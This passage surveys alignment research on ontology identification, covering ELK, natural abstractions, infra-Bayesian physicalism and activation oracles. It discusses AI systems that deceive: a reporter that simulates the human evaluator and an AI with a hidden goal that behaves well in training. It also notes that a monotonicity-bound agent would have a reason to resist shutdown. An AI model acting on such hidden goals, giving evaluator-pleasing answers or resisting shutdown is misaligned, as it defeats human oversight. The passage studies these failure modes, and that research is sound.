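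They used the term roughly as earlier researchers had, and said that anyone who finds ELK important should give MIRI's researchers significant credit. They also called the pointers problem essentially equivalent. But their predictor had finished learning, so it did not go through an ontological crisis, and they were less confident than earlier writers that it would contain anything like a world-model. They considered a mismatch between solid objects and atoms a useful picture but an unlikely case. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither more nor less detailed than human ones and people have no words for them. They set decision theory and counterfactuals aside because they thought it hard even to say what one wants from a solution before meeting a concrete situation that needs one.

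The builder's other main approach is to prefer reporters that compute their answers in the right way. The predictor has to compute what the robber does before it can compute what the camera shows. A penalty for using results from late in that calculation should therefore favour the direct translator, which can answer once the theft has been computed, over the human simulator, which needs the predicted video.

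The counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still leave it alone. A reporter rewarded for answering early can save time by stopping as soon as it can predict what people will believe.

In early 2022 the centre invited others to play the builder. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of \$5,000 to \$20,000. One winner, Sam Marks, suggested requiring the reporter's answers to change only a little when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen showing a film of the diamond, and raises the screen faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's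 video. When asked each time whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers "no" nine times and then "yes", while the direct translator keeps answering "no".

This resembles the "slow" features that Taylor and colleagues proposed for the delusion box, and it has a similar weakness. Change in the world can only be measured by change in the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its description of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but can greatly change the world it describes. It would then be the honest reporter whose answers change abruptly.

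Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about training of this kind. They call an answer $y$ honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable, given its observations $o$:

$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;P_{\text{agent}}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every } \hat y.$$

An evaluator rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Even an evaluator that is perfect in training may make mistakes elsewhere. For example, an engineer may label simple programs correctly but miss a subtle bug in a harder one. An agent that simulates the engineer can then earn as much reward in training as an honest one, so a training method that selects only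 on reward may produce the simulator.

The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods are more likely to produce some kinds of network than others. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the world have exactly the same variables, so there is no mismatch of ontologies, but the agent can still end up simulating its evaluator. Solving ontology identification would therefore not be enough to guarantee honest answers.

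### Finding gliders

Christiano next looked for the reason behind a pattern in a model's predictions. In 2022 he worked through an example in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

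Imagine scientists who do not know these rules and see the grid only through two sensors, A and B. The sensors lie on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, and each reports whether its own cell is alive. A glider that passes A reaches B after $25\times 4=100$ steps. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on only 0.0001 per cent of steps, but the scientists see this happen on 0.01 per cent. They suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it looks like.

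The scientists train a model that predicts the readings well. It fills a large grid at random, with a tenth of the cells alive, and simulates 1,000 steps. The model contains cells but no variable for gliders, just as the thermostat's quantum model has no list of atoms. The scientists want to know which of the A–B patterns come from gliders and which are coincidences.

Christiano proposes searching for an argument that explains why the model produces so many A–B patterns. The simplest argument treats every cell as independent. Under that assumption, the share of live cells would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent after one step and about 0.75 per cent after two. This argument gives no connection between the sensors, so it doesn't explain why the patterns are so common.

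A better argument also includes the chance that the random starting grid contains a glider. Five particular cells are all alive with probability $0.1^5$, and a glider cycles through four shapes, so the chance is roughly $4\times 0.1^5$, or 0.004 per cent, for each starting position. If nothing is in its way, the glider moves past A and then B under the rules.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of steps with an A–B pattern |
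|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 0.0001% |
| Christiano's rough argument about gliders | 0.004% |
| What the scientists observe | 0.01% |

The estimate is still too low, partly because gliders can also form later, but it is 40 times the rate for coincidences.

The argument can also be used to detect gliders. When a new A–B pattern occurs, a program checks whether the events in the argument took place, that is, whether a glider appeared and met no obstacle. If one glider passed A and hit debris while a different glider reached B, the program classifies the pattern as a coincidence. The scientists don't need to understand what a glider is if someone can automate both the search for arguments and the check.

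The difficult cases are real gliders with an unusual origin. A "glider gun" keeps producing gliders, but the argument covers only gliders present at the start, so the program would reject those from the gun. Christiano tentatively proposes looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. The program would consider only arguments that explain both the A–B patterns in the training data and why A and B each fired in the new case. To explain why B fired, such an argument has to include a glider travelling from A, wherever that glider came from. If A and B had fired for unrelated reasons, separate explanations would be enough.

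Another difficulty is that someone can always split an argument in two. Suppose cell number 33,004 is alive in the new case but was hardly ever alive in training. An argument restricted to grids where that cell is dead explains nearly all the training data but does not apply to the new case. A program that searched for any such argument would treat every new case as suspicious. Christiano hoped that a precise definition of an argument would exclude these artificial splits, but he did not yet have one.

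He applies the same method to strawberries, whose colour, flavour and seeds usually occur together for the same reason. By this test, an atom-for-atom copy is not a strawberry, since its properties occur together only because a machine copied them. Christiano at first thought this result was a bug but came to think it was right. Someone who asks an AI to move her across town, for example, does not want it to kill her and build a replica there.

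Yudkowsky's idea of finding diamond by its atomic structure leads to the opposite conclusion about copies. Which conclusion is better depends on what the person wants. Someone who needs a diamond for a drill won't care whether it was mined or made in a laboratory, but a detector trained only on mined diamonds might reject the laboratory one.

### Would a safe method answer every question?

One group of researchers responded to the 2021 report by supposing that somebody had found a reliable, automatic method of ontology identification. The method deals with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and an easy set of cases in which people always answer correctly. It takes a predictor and labelled examples from the easy set, and returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

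The researchers can extend these guarantees by applying the method to its own results. The reporter's "yes" in a new case must be right, so they can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always train another predictor whose calculations help with a case they have not covered, each round adds at least one case. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases and 200 of them are easy. After at most 800 rounds, the reporters have together found every "yes", and all other cases must be "no". With infinitely many cases the process might never finish, and the group did not prove that it would converge on the full set of answers.

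The group doubted that any method could do this, because answers in very unfamiliar cases depend on what people value. Their example is an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and soon starves. An owner who had asked only whether the dog would be healthy would not want the answer to be "yes". But a mirror-image diamond is still perfectly good. The labelled examples covered only plain facts, so it is unclear how the method could have learned to treat the dog and the diamond differently. The group argued that stopping before the strange cases does not help, because the method would need information about people's values to recognize where to stop. They did not claim to have a formal proof that such a method is impossible.

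One commenter replied that a reporter does not have to answer everything. It could report that a case is ambiguous, and the AI could choose a plan that leaves the diamond whole and clearly in the vault. Another commenter pointed out that the group had first excluded cases where the question has no clear meaning, then been surprised that the method could answer them. The more cases one includes, the stronger the assumption that a useful predictor always exists.

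The second reply seems right, and it removes most of the paradox, since the strange conclusion comes from an equally strange assumption. But the dog case is still a problem for the first reply. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would not think her question was ambiguous, so it is hard to see how her examples could teach a reporter to treat it as ambiguous.

Christiano and colleagues had deliberately left out such cases, which they call the "other half" of ontology identification, and they refer readers to work on model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong defines model splintering as what happens when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together. For example, an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always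 match, so the reward could refer to either without making a difference. Then the AI learns to edit the words. Armstrong wants it to detect that the features no longer match and propose several new versions of its goal.

He also describes the translation between models mathematically. Each model is a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. For instance, the old model might be the gas laws, which relate pressure, volume and temperature, and the newer one might consist of bouncing atoms. If translating the newer model back gives exactly the old distribution, the newer model only adds detail. If the distributions differ, it also reveals errors in the old model.

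Sometimes an old concept has more than one successor. Armstrong's example is temperature, which people first knew as the feeling of a hot or cold day. Physicists now define it by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, while neuroscientists study the feeling. If the thermostat's programmer wanted people to be comfortable, the physicists' definition may be the wrong one to carry over, even though it fits the new model.

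### A concept in the model and a goal that refers to it

Language models learn from human writing and can discuss diamonds, strawberries and happiness. This has led to a dispute over whether the problem is now much easier. In one online exchange, a writer who shared MIRI's pessimism argued that it is not, because a model can understand a concept without having a goal that refers to it. Training will correct an AI's false beliefs about chemistry because they lead to mistakes, but a wrong goal need not lead to any. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might believe that making diamond for its programmers will give it more opportunity to do so. It would then behave in training exactly like an AI that wants diamond.

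An opponent answered that developers decide what training rewards. If half of the examples test whether a model behaves well, training penalises bad behaviour as much as false beliefs. Corrections also become finer as training continues. For instance, a model that has learned never to lie can later learn that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer.

Training can shape behaviour in great detail, as the opponent says, but the AI that wants to calculate π already behaves perfectly in training, so there is nothing to correct. The same is true of the human simulator, which gives correct answers for the wrong reason. The dispute is therefore about which of several equally successful solutions training tends to find, and we can't determine that from the fact that a model understands the concept.

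Armstrong is more hopeful. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the goal that best fits the data will always be to produce more such videos. He expects the second-best fit to be roughly the happiness of actual people, which fits far better than, say, stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. Designers might then only have to rule out the goal of making videos. He says he strongly believes this but has not proved it. His expectation is more plausible for a model that already has a concept of human happiness than for one that would have to invent it, so language models have probably made this part of the problem easier.

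Language models may have made honest reporting harder to recognize, though. A model that predicts human writing has to represent what people believe as well as what is true, so it has what it needs to act as a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues warned that, as language models surpass human abilities, it may become less clear whether they are stating their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say.

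### Experiments on extracting what models know

Researchers have since tested several ways of getting information out of language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) comes close to the original idea of a reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes in another model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and answers ordinary questions about them. In one test, the researchers trained a model to play the game Taboo, in which it must lead the user to a secret word, such as "tree", without using it. They fed the model's activations to the oracle, which identified both the word and the aim of the game. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with this kind of extra training.

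Both models had learned the ordinary English word "tree", so the experiment tested finding hidden information, not translating between different ontologies. The experimenters also knew the secret and could check the answer, which nobody could do for the perfect copy in the vault.

The oracle may also be wrong without any sign. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle answers in plain sentences that do not indicate how certain it is, and that its developers found it often answers even when its confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the Taboo game to study another failure, in which further training leaves an oracle with a blind spot for a particular concept. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could miss the information she was looking for.

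Other researchers compare what a model reports with what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test in which a model first estimates the probability of some fact, such as whether a patient is ill. In a separate conversation, it gets the same information and must choose an action. The researchers then try to predict the truth, first from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. If the reported probability contains all the model's information about the question, adding the action should not improve the prediction. If adding it cut the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.15, for example, that 25 per cent improvement would show that the action contained information missing from the report.

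*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a single underlying belief about each case from many of a model's responses, then measures how well that belief predicts the model's other responses. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability achieves more than 90 per cent of the full set's predictive performance. Weaker models' answers summarise their beliefs much less well, and those beliefs are less coherently related to what the models do.

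This is encouraging for asking capable models simple questions, at least when the model has no reason to hide the answers. It does not rule out a human simulator, because a model that consistently spoke and acted on what a human would believe could also score well.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) deals with the human simulator more directly. During training, the model is told how good its evaluator is, and it learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality. When people later use the model, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal, hoping it will draw on knowledge that none of its real evaluators had. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate. It might answer with what it knows, or with what a somewhat better human evaluator would believe, like the reporter that checked for all hundred weaknesses in the camera.

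## 2020–2026: answers that keep decision theory

Demski and Kosoy suspected that ontology problems came partly from how decision theory describes goals, whereas Christiano and his co-authors set decision theory aside while they looked for human concepts inside a predictor. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argued that an agent's values don't have to be a function of complete physical states. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed that values should depend on which computations the universe runs.

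### Values without complete worlds

Demski begins with a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function is a program that takes in a world and returns a number. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the program has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The thermostat agent had a utility function of this kind.

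Demski thinks an orthodox Bayesian can reject this view by using the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. In this framework, an agent has beliefs and values about events, which are statements it can consider, such as "the room is warm". It can negate events or join them with "and" or "or". A complete world would be an event too specific for any detail to be added. The framework doesn't need such events, and under its axioms every event can even be split further. Tables and quarks therefore have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience.

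Each event $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a value $U(A)$, which is how well the agent would expect things to go if $A$ were true. For two events that cannot both happen, the values have to satisfy

$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Someone who prefers one museum to another should rank "one or the other" between them. The agent evaluates events directly and only has to keep the values consistent with one another, whereas under reductive utility it would calculate an event's value from the worlds that belong to it.

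### Splitting the diamond

Carbon-14 shows how this helps. Suppose an agent thinks that a box is equally likely to hold a diamond, which it values at 10, or nothing, which it values at 0. It then learns about isotopes and concludes that a fifth of such diamonds consist of carbon-14. The event "diamond" splits into two, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. If the agent still values "diamond" at 10, the new values $x$ and $y$ must satisfy $0.4x+0.1y=0.5\times 10$. Many pairs do:

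| Attitude to carbon-14 | Value of a carbon-12 diamond | Value of a carbon-14 diamond | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It is second-rate | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| It doesn't count | 12.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing else counts | 0 | 50 | 10 |

The box is worth 5 in every row, so the agent can decide whether to pay 4 for it before it has any opinion about isotopes. A classical utility function would have failed here, but these values stay coherent. This method always works when the agent's new picture of the world only adds detail, because giving each new event the value of the event it came from never breaks the rule.

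However, coherence doesn't determine how the agent should choose between the two kinds of diamond, or what its values refer to. An agent that assigns its value of 10 to the event "the camera shows a diamond" is just as coherent as one that wants the diamond itself.

It is worse when a discovery removes the old event instead of splitting it. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, write the value of an event as

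$$U(A)=\frac{v(A)}{P(A)},$$

where $v$ is a quantity that simply adds up when incompatible events are combined. If "diamond" means a lattice of indivisible carbon atoms and the agent becomes certain that atoms have parts, $P(A)$ is zero and the fraction is undefined. Herrmann and colleagues drop such events from the framework, which they consider an advantage because nobody should have to rank things she thinks impossible. But for an agent in an ontological crisis, the dropped event may have been its whole goal, and the formula does not say which new event should take its place. If the agent keeps a tiny probability for indivisible atoms, it may behave like Soares's system, which bet everything on a theory it hardly believed.

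In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology was real but found at most a hint of a solution. In her view, a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how evidence changes their values, and would then need a proof that such an agent does well. The diamond example supports her, because what counts as the same event has to be decided before the formula applies.

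### The button

Demski's other argument concerns an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from a complete history, because a program checking each day for a press would search forever if the agent never pressed the button.

An agent that evaluates events avoids this problem. Suppose it assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days without a press, the chance that it will ever press has fallen to 1/9, and its expected utility to about −7.8. The agent can work out that it should press at once without examining an infinite history.

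Kosoy replied that this depends on choosing convenient probabilities. If the button is pressed on day $n$ exactly when a randomly chosen program halts after $n$ steps, the probability that it is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. Demski hoped that logical induction would handle such cases. He admitted that when delay has real benefits, an agent relying on logical induction might put off the press forever while coherently believing that it would press later. Its designers would want to correct it, but they could not justify the correction by appealing to coherence.

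He later conceded that he had combined several points into a "false dichotomy for illustration". The point that matters for ontologies is that values can attach directly to events, and this doesn't depend on whether the utility function is computable.

### Acts as events

The Jeffrey-Bolker framework also lets an agent assign probabilities to its own acts. In Leonard Savage's standard 1954 theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent has to rank every such function. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this includes absurd acts, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The agent also has no probabilities for its own acts, because they are not part of any state. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, "I will cooperate" is an event like any other, which suits an agent that is part of the world.

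The framework doesn't settle how the agent should choose, since it fits both evidential and causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, the agent picks the act with the highest $U$. Against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers what its act would bring about, holds the copy's move fixed, and defects. Herrmann and colleagues say the framework is only a starting point, and one of them thinks it needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see itself as in control of something.

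### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy wanted a theory for agents whose learning problems are not realizable. Her theory, infra-Bayesianism, replaces a single probability distribution with a set $\mathcal P$ of them. The agent takes the action whose worst case over the set is best:

$$\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ E_P[\,U\mid a\,].$$

The learner that considered only two biased coins kept changing its mind about a fair one. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead consider every probability of heads from 25 to 75 per cent, a range that includes the truth. It values a bet by its lowest expected payoff across that range, so a bet that pays 10 on heads is worth 2.5 to it. It would rather have 3 for certain, but it would take the bet over a certain 2. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least the value it assigned.

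In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Daniel Filan asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average the set of distributions into one. She gave the example of a sequence in which the even bits follow a rule and the odd bits follow no pattern the agent has considered. A Bayesian with the wrong assumptions about the odd bits may fail to learn the rule for the even ones, whereas a set of distributions can leave the odd bits entirely open.

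### Which programs the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel applied this to naturalized induction. They wanted hypotheses without bridge rules, because bridge rules favour strange beliefs. If someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, every pixel goes black. For an agent like AIXI, "physics changes when every pixel goes black" is only slightly more complicated than "physics stays the same", because a black image is simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs. Described physically, the same event is a complicated arrangement of cloth and glass, so a law that mentioned it would be very contrived.

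They make the same objection to any map from physical states into a fixed ontology of values, the method de Blanc used to translate goals. Once the agent's language has a basic term for paperclips, the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red becomes simple to state. They argue that even a correct map would therefore distort the agent's beliefs.

Their alternative is a joint belief about the state $s$ of the physical universe and a table $y$ that lists the output of every program the agent might consider. Each hypothesis can describe $s$ in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields, but $y$ has the same form in all of them. An agent that hasn't worked out $7\times 9$ has to allow for tables that list its value as 63 and others that list it as 16. The two parts are connected, because the agent may believe that a calculator's screen will show the correct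 value of $7\times 9$.

From such a belief, a procedure called the bridge transform works out which programs the universe is running. The universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. These probabilities divide into three parts:

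| Probability | What the lamp does | Does it depend on the program? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | It is on for either output | No |
| 0.2 | It is off for either output | No |
| 0.6 | It is on for 0 and off for 1 | Yes |

The transform assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to the universe running the program. If the lamp had behaved the same way for both outputs, there would have been no evidence that the program was running.

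In general, the transform adds a set $\alpha$ of the tables that the facts of physics leave open. If every table in $\alpha$ has $7\times 9=63$, then something in the universe has computed it, perhaps a calculator or a child arranging marbles in a grid. The transform allows a combination of $y$, $\alpha$ and $s$ if $y$ belongs to $\alpha$ and swapping $y$ for any other table in $\alpha$ gives something that the original hypothesis also allowed.

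### Goals about computations

The agent's goal is a loss function $L(y,\alpha)$, where lower is better. Kosoy and Appel score a policy $\pi$, a rule for what to do after each possible history, by its worst expected loss:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha).$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over the transformed beliefs in which the agent's own program outputs what $\pi$ prescribes. The physical state $s$ does not appear in the formula because the agent discards it after the transform has used it to find $\alpha$. A move from atoms to quantum fields can therefore change the agent's estimate of which programs are running, but it cannot leave $L$ undefined.

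To build a diamond maximizer on this plan, a designer writes a program that simulates a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. The agent then tries to make the universe compute histories that contain a lot of diamond. Unlike Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic, a physicalist agent would still value a diamond that turned out to be a pattern in a giant computer's memory, because its goal defines diamond as a pattern that carries out the right computation.

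In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy describes this as solving ontology identification by asserting that tables and sets of tables are the correct ontology and providing methods for translating other ontologies into it. This statement meets Yudkowsky's earlier request that anyone who relies on a final ontology say so.

A designer still has to write the program, and Kosoy and Appel note that the designer could define diamond in classical or in quantum terms. The two definitions might agree in our universe but not in others. They regard the choice as a matter of definition, and leave theories that involve chance as an open problem. Theories that are slightly false are also a problem. Real matter doesn't follow classical mechanics exactly, so it isn't obvious that our universe runs a classical simulation of a room. Kosoy and Appel suggest leaving the theory incomplete, so that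 it permits a range of behaviour. The designer would then have to decide how wide a range still counts as a room.

The agent also treats a simulation of a thing as the thing itself. Kosoy told Filan that some people will object to this and others may find it liberating. It would be a serious fault for the thermostat's owner, because the agent could simulate a warm room on a computer and let the real room freeze. This is similar to what the system in the delusion box does, except that this agent would have achieved its goal exactly as written.

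### The monotonicity objection

The 2021 version of the theory implies that an agent can never prefer that fewer computations run. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

It follows from the words "at least" in the lamp example. The transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal further computations below the level of quarks. An agent that wanted some program not to run would have to assume the worst case, that the program was running whatever the agent did.

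Kosoy's example in the comments is a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green one. Writing the experiences that the universe computes in brackets, its loss function has to satisfy

$$L(\text{none})\ \ge\ L(\text{red})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{none})\ \ge\ L(\text{green})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}).$$

If someone found the red room so painful that she would rather experience nothing, she would need $L(\text{red})$ to be greater than $L(\text{none})$, which the principle forbids. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, so the agent has a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about the world, no outcome is worse than the destruction of everything, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never be bad.

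Kosoy and Appel admitted that this was odd and that humans seem to have preferences of the forbidden kind. They listed four possible explanations, starting with the most plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so.
2. Something is wrong with the theory.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for dying over suffering may really express some hope of an afterlife.
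4. The principle is correct and people should accept it.

They also argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that obeyed the principle would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, only some of them good. They saw little incentive for an AI to do this, except perhaps when it has to satisfy several people and gives Alice a world in which terrible things happen to Bob. These arguments are a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but they do not justify the principle itself. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

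*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) traces the problem to planning for the worst case. An ordinary agent that suspects hidden computations has no reason to expect more torture than ice cream among them, so the two roughly cancel out and it still tries to prevent the torture it knows about. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes that the quarks are full of torture and contain no ice cream. This diagnosis seems right, because the principle comes from combining unlimited hidden detail with worst-case reasoning.

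### The 2025 repair

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the restriction. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the beliefs in which as few computations run as the hypothesis permits. In the lamp example, the program would run with probability exactly 0.6 instead of at least 0.6. The agent can now be confident that a program is not running, so it can also want a program not to run.

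More information should only rule out possibilities, but under this repair it can reverse a confident conclusion. Suppose a hypothesis has only one possible physical state and leaves a program's output completely open. The conservative transform then implies that nothing in the universe depends on the program. If the agent narrows the hypothesis to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the universe is running the program. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change, which they called "cheap" and expected to damage the agent's ability to learn.

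Whether it does is still unknown. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the biggest gap in the theory is now the lack of results about learning, such as bounds on how much a physicalist agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. The thermostat agent would also need the theory to represent quantum mechanics, and Kosoy has worked out how to do this. But several of the proofs in that work rely on monotonicity, so someone would have to revisit them for the non-monotonic version.

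### Whether the two problems had to part

In MIRI's agenda, ontology identification and the theory of counterfactuals were separate problems that different researchers could work on. Kosoy and Appel took up both problems together, asking what the loss should be a function of and what would happen if the agent followed another policy. They found that answering each question required the bridge transform.

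The loss function clearly depends on which programs the universe runs. The counterfactuals depend on this too, because of false memories. Someone might simulate the agent with a made-up past, and if the agent held itself responsible for that copy's choices, it could never trust its own memory and so could never learn. The agent therefore counts a memory as real only if the universe has run the agent's program at every earlier step of that memory, which it can check only by knowing which programs run. The agent treats its choice as the output of a program, so against an exact copy it considers joint cooperation and joint defection, as Soares and Fallenstein thought it should.

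So the subject did not require the separation, which was a choice of method. It also did not require abstraction to come first, as Wentworth thought it should, since Kosoy and Appel built a decision theory that handles changing physics without a theory of abstraction. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework is weaker evidence because it puts acts and goals in one language but specifies neither the decision rule nor what the goal means.

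Neither approach finds what a person wants, since Demski's agent needs to be given the right event and Kosoy's the right program. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values might be a loss function stated in some "theory of people" implicit in the brain, but nobody can yet extract that theory from a brain, which is the pointers problem again. The advantage they claim is that all physicalist loss functions take the same kind of input, so a user's loss function could be given to an AI with different sensors and actions without Wentworth's translation $g$. This works only if the user's values already have this form, but Kosoy and Appel's preferred explanation of the monotonicity principle was that humans are not perfect physicalists.

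## 2021–2026: conditions under which two models share a concept

Kosoy and Appel designed an agent that does not need a function $g$ to translate an AI's variables into a human's. Wentworth instead looked for conditions under which such a function must exist, and conjectured in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that most human concepts meet them. According to this hypothesis, most physical systems have a summary that is much smaller than the system but contains everything about it that matters far away. These summaries would be the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

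If the hypothesis is true, the thermostat's quantum model probably contains temperature. But "a wide variety of minds" and "roughly" are too vague to establish whether a particular model contains a particular concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a test that an agent can apply to one of its own concepts. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Starting from this problem, Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can be sure that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts, without knowing what those concepts are.

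### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An observation can be large, such as the state of all the air in one half of a room. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda_A$ and Bob with $\Lambda_B$. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make the same predictions:

$$P_A(X_1,X_2)=P_B(X_1,X_2).$$

They also assume that each agent's latent fully explains why the two observations are related, a condition they call mediation:

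$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

For example, someone who sees a loaded die land on six many times will expect more sixes. If she already knew exactly how the die was loaded, earlier rolls would not help her predict later ones, so the loading mediates between them.

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out its value:

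$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)\quad\text{with probability }1.$$

Temperature comes close to satisfying both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the air in a room gives almost the same estimate of it, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules by the door gives almost no further information about the motion of those by the window. Redundancy requires all parts of a system to have the same summary, whereas in Wentworth's 2020 definition each part had its own.

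### The translation theorem

Under these assumptions, Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda_A$ is natural if and only if it is a function of every latent $\Lambda_B$ that Bob might use.

For any fixed value of Bob's latent, $\Lambda_B$, the variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can't always be equal unless neither varies. Each value of $\Lambda_B$ therefore leaves only one possible value for $\Lambda_A$, which is why a natural latent always translates.

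For the converse, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use, it must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also have used $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, and it therefore satisfies redundancy.

The converse is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a Bob whose only concept is a raw copy of an observation. A concept that fails the test may still translate into every mind anyone is likely to meet or build, but Alice has no guarantee that it will.

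Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $X$, and let $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ be the information that the observations still share once $\Lambda$ is known. If Bob's latent misses mediation by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and either observation leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

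$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

One way to check this takes two steps:

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le I(\Lambda_A;X_1\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1),$$

$$I(\Lambda_A;X_1\mid\Lambda_B)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2).$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives one mediation error and two redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the bound to an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the bound, someone who knew the bias, or any other latent that explains how the batches are related, would have at most about 0.12 bits.

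### One shared bit

Suppose two flats on the same street each send in a report. A report states whether it is raining and whether the flat's kettle is on. Rain and each kettle are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The joint probabilities are:

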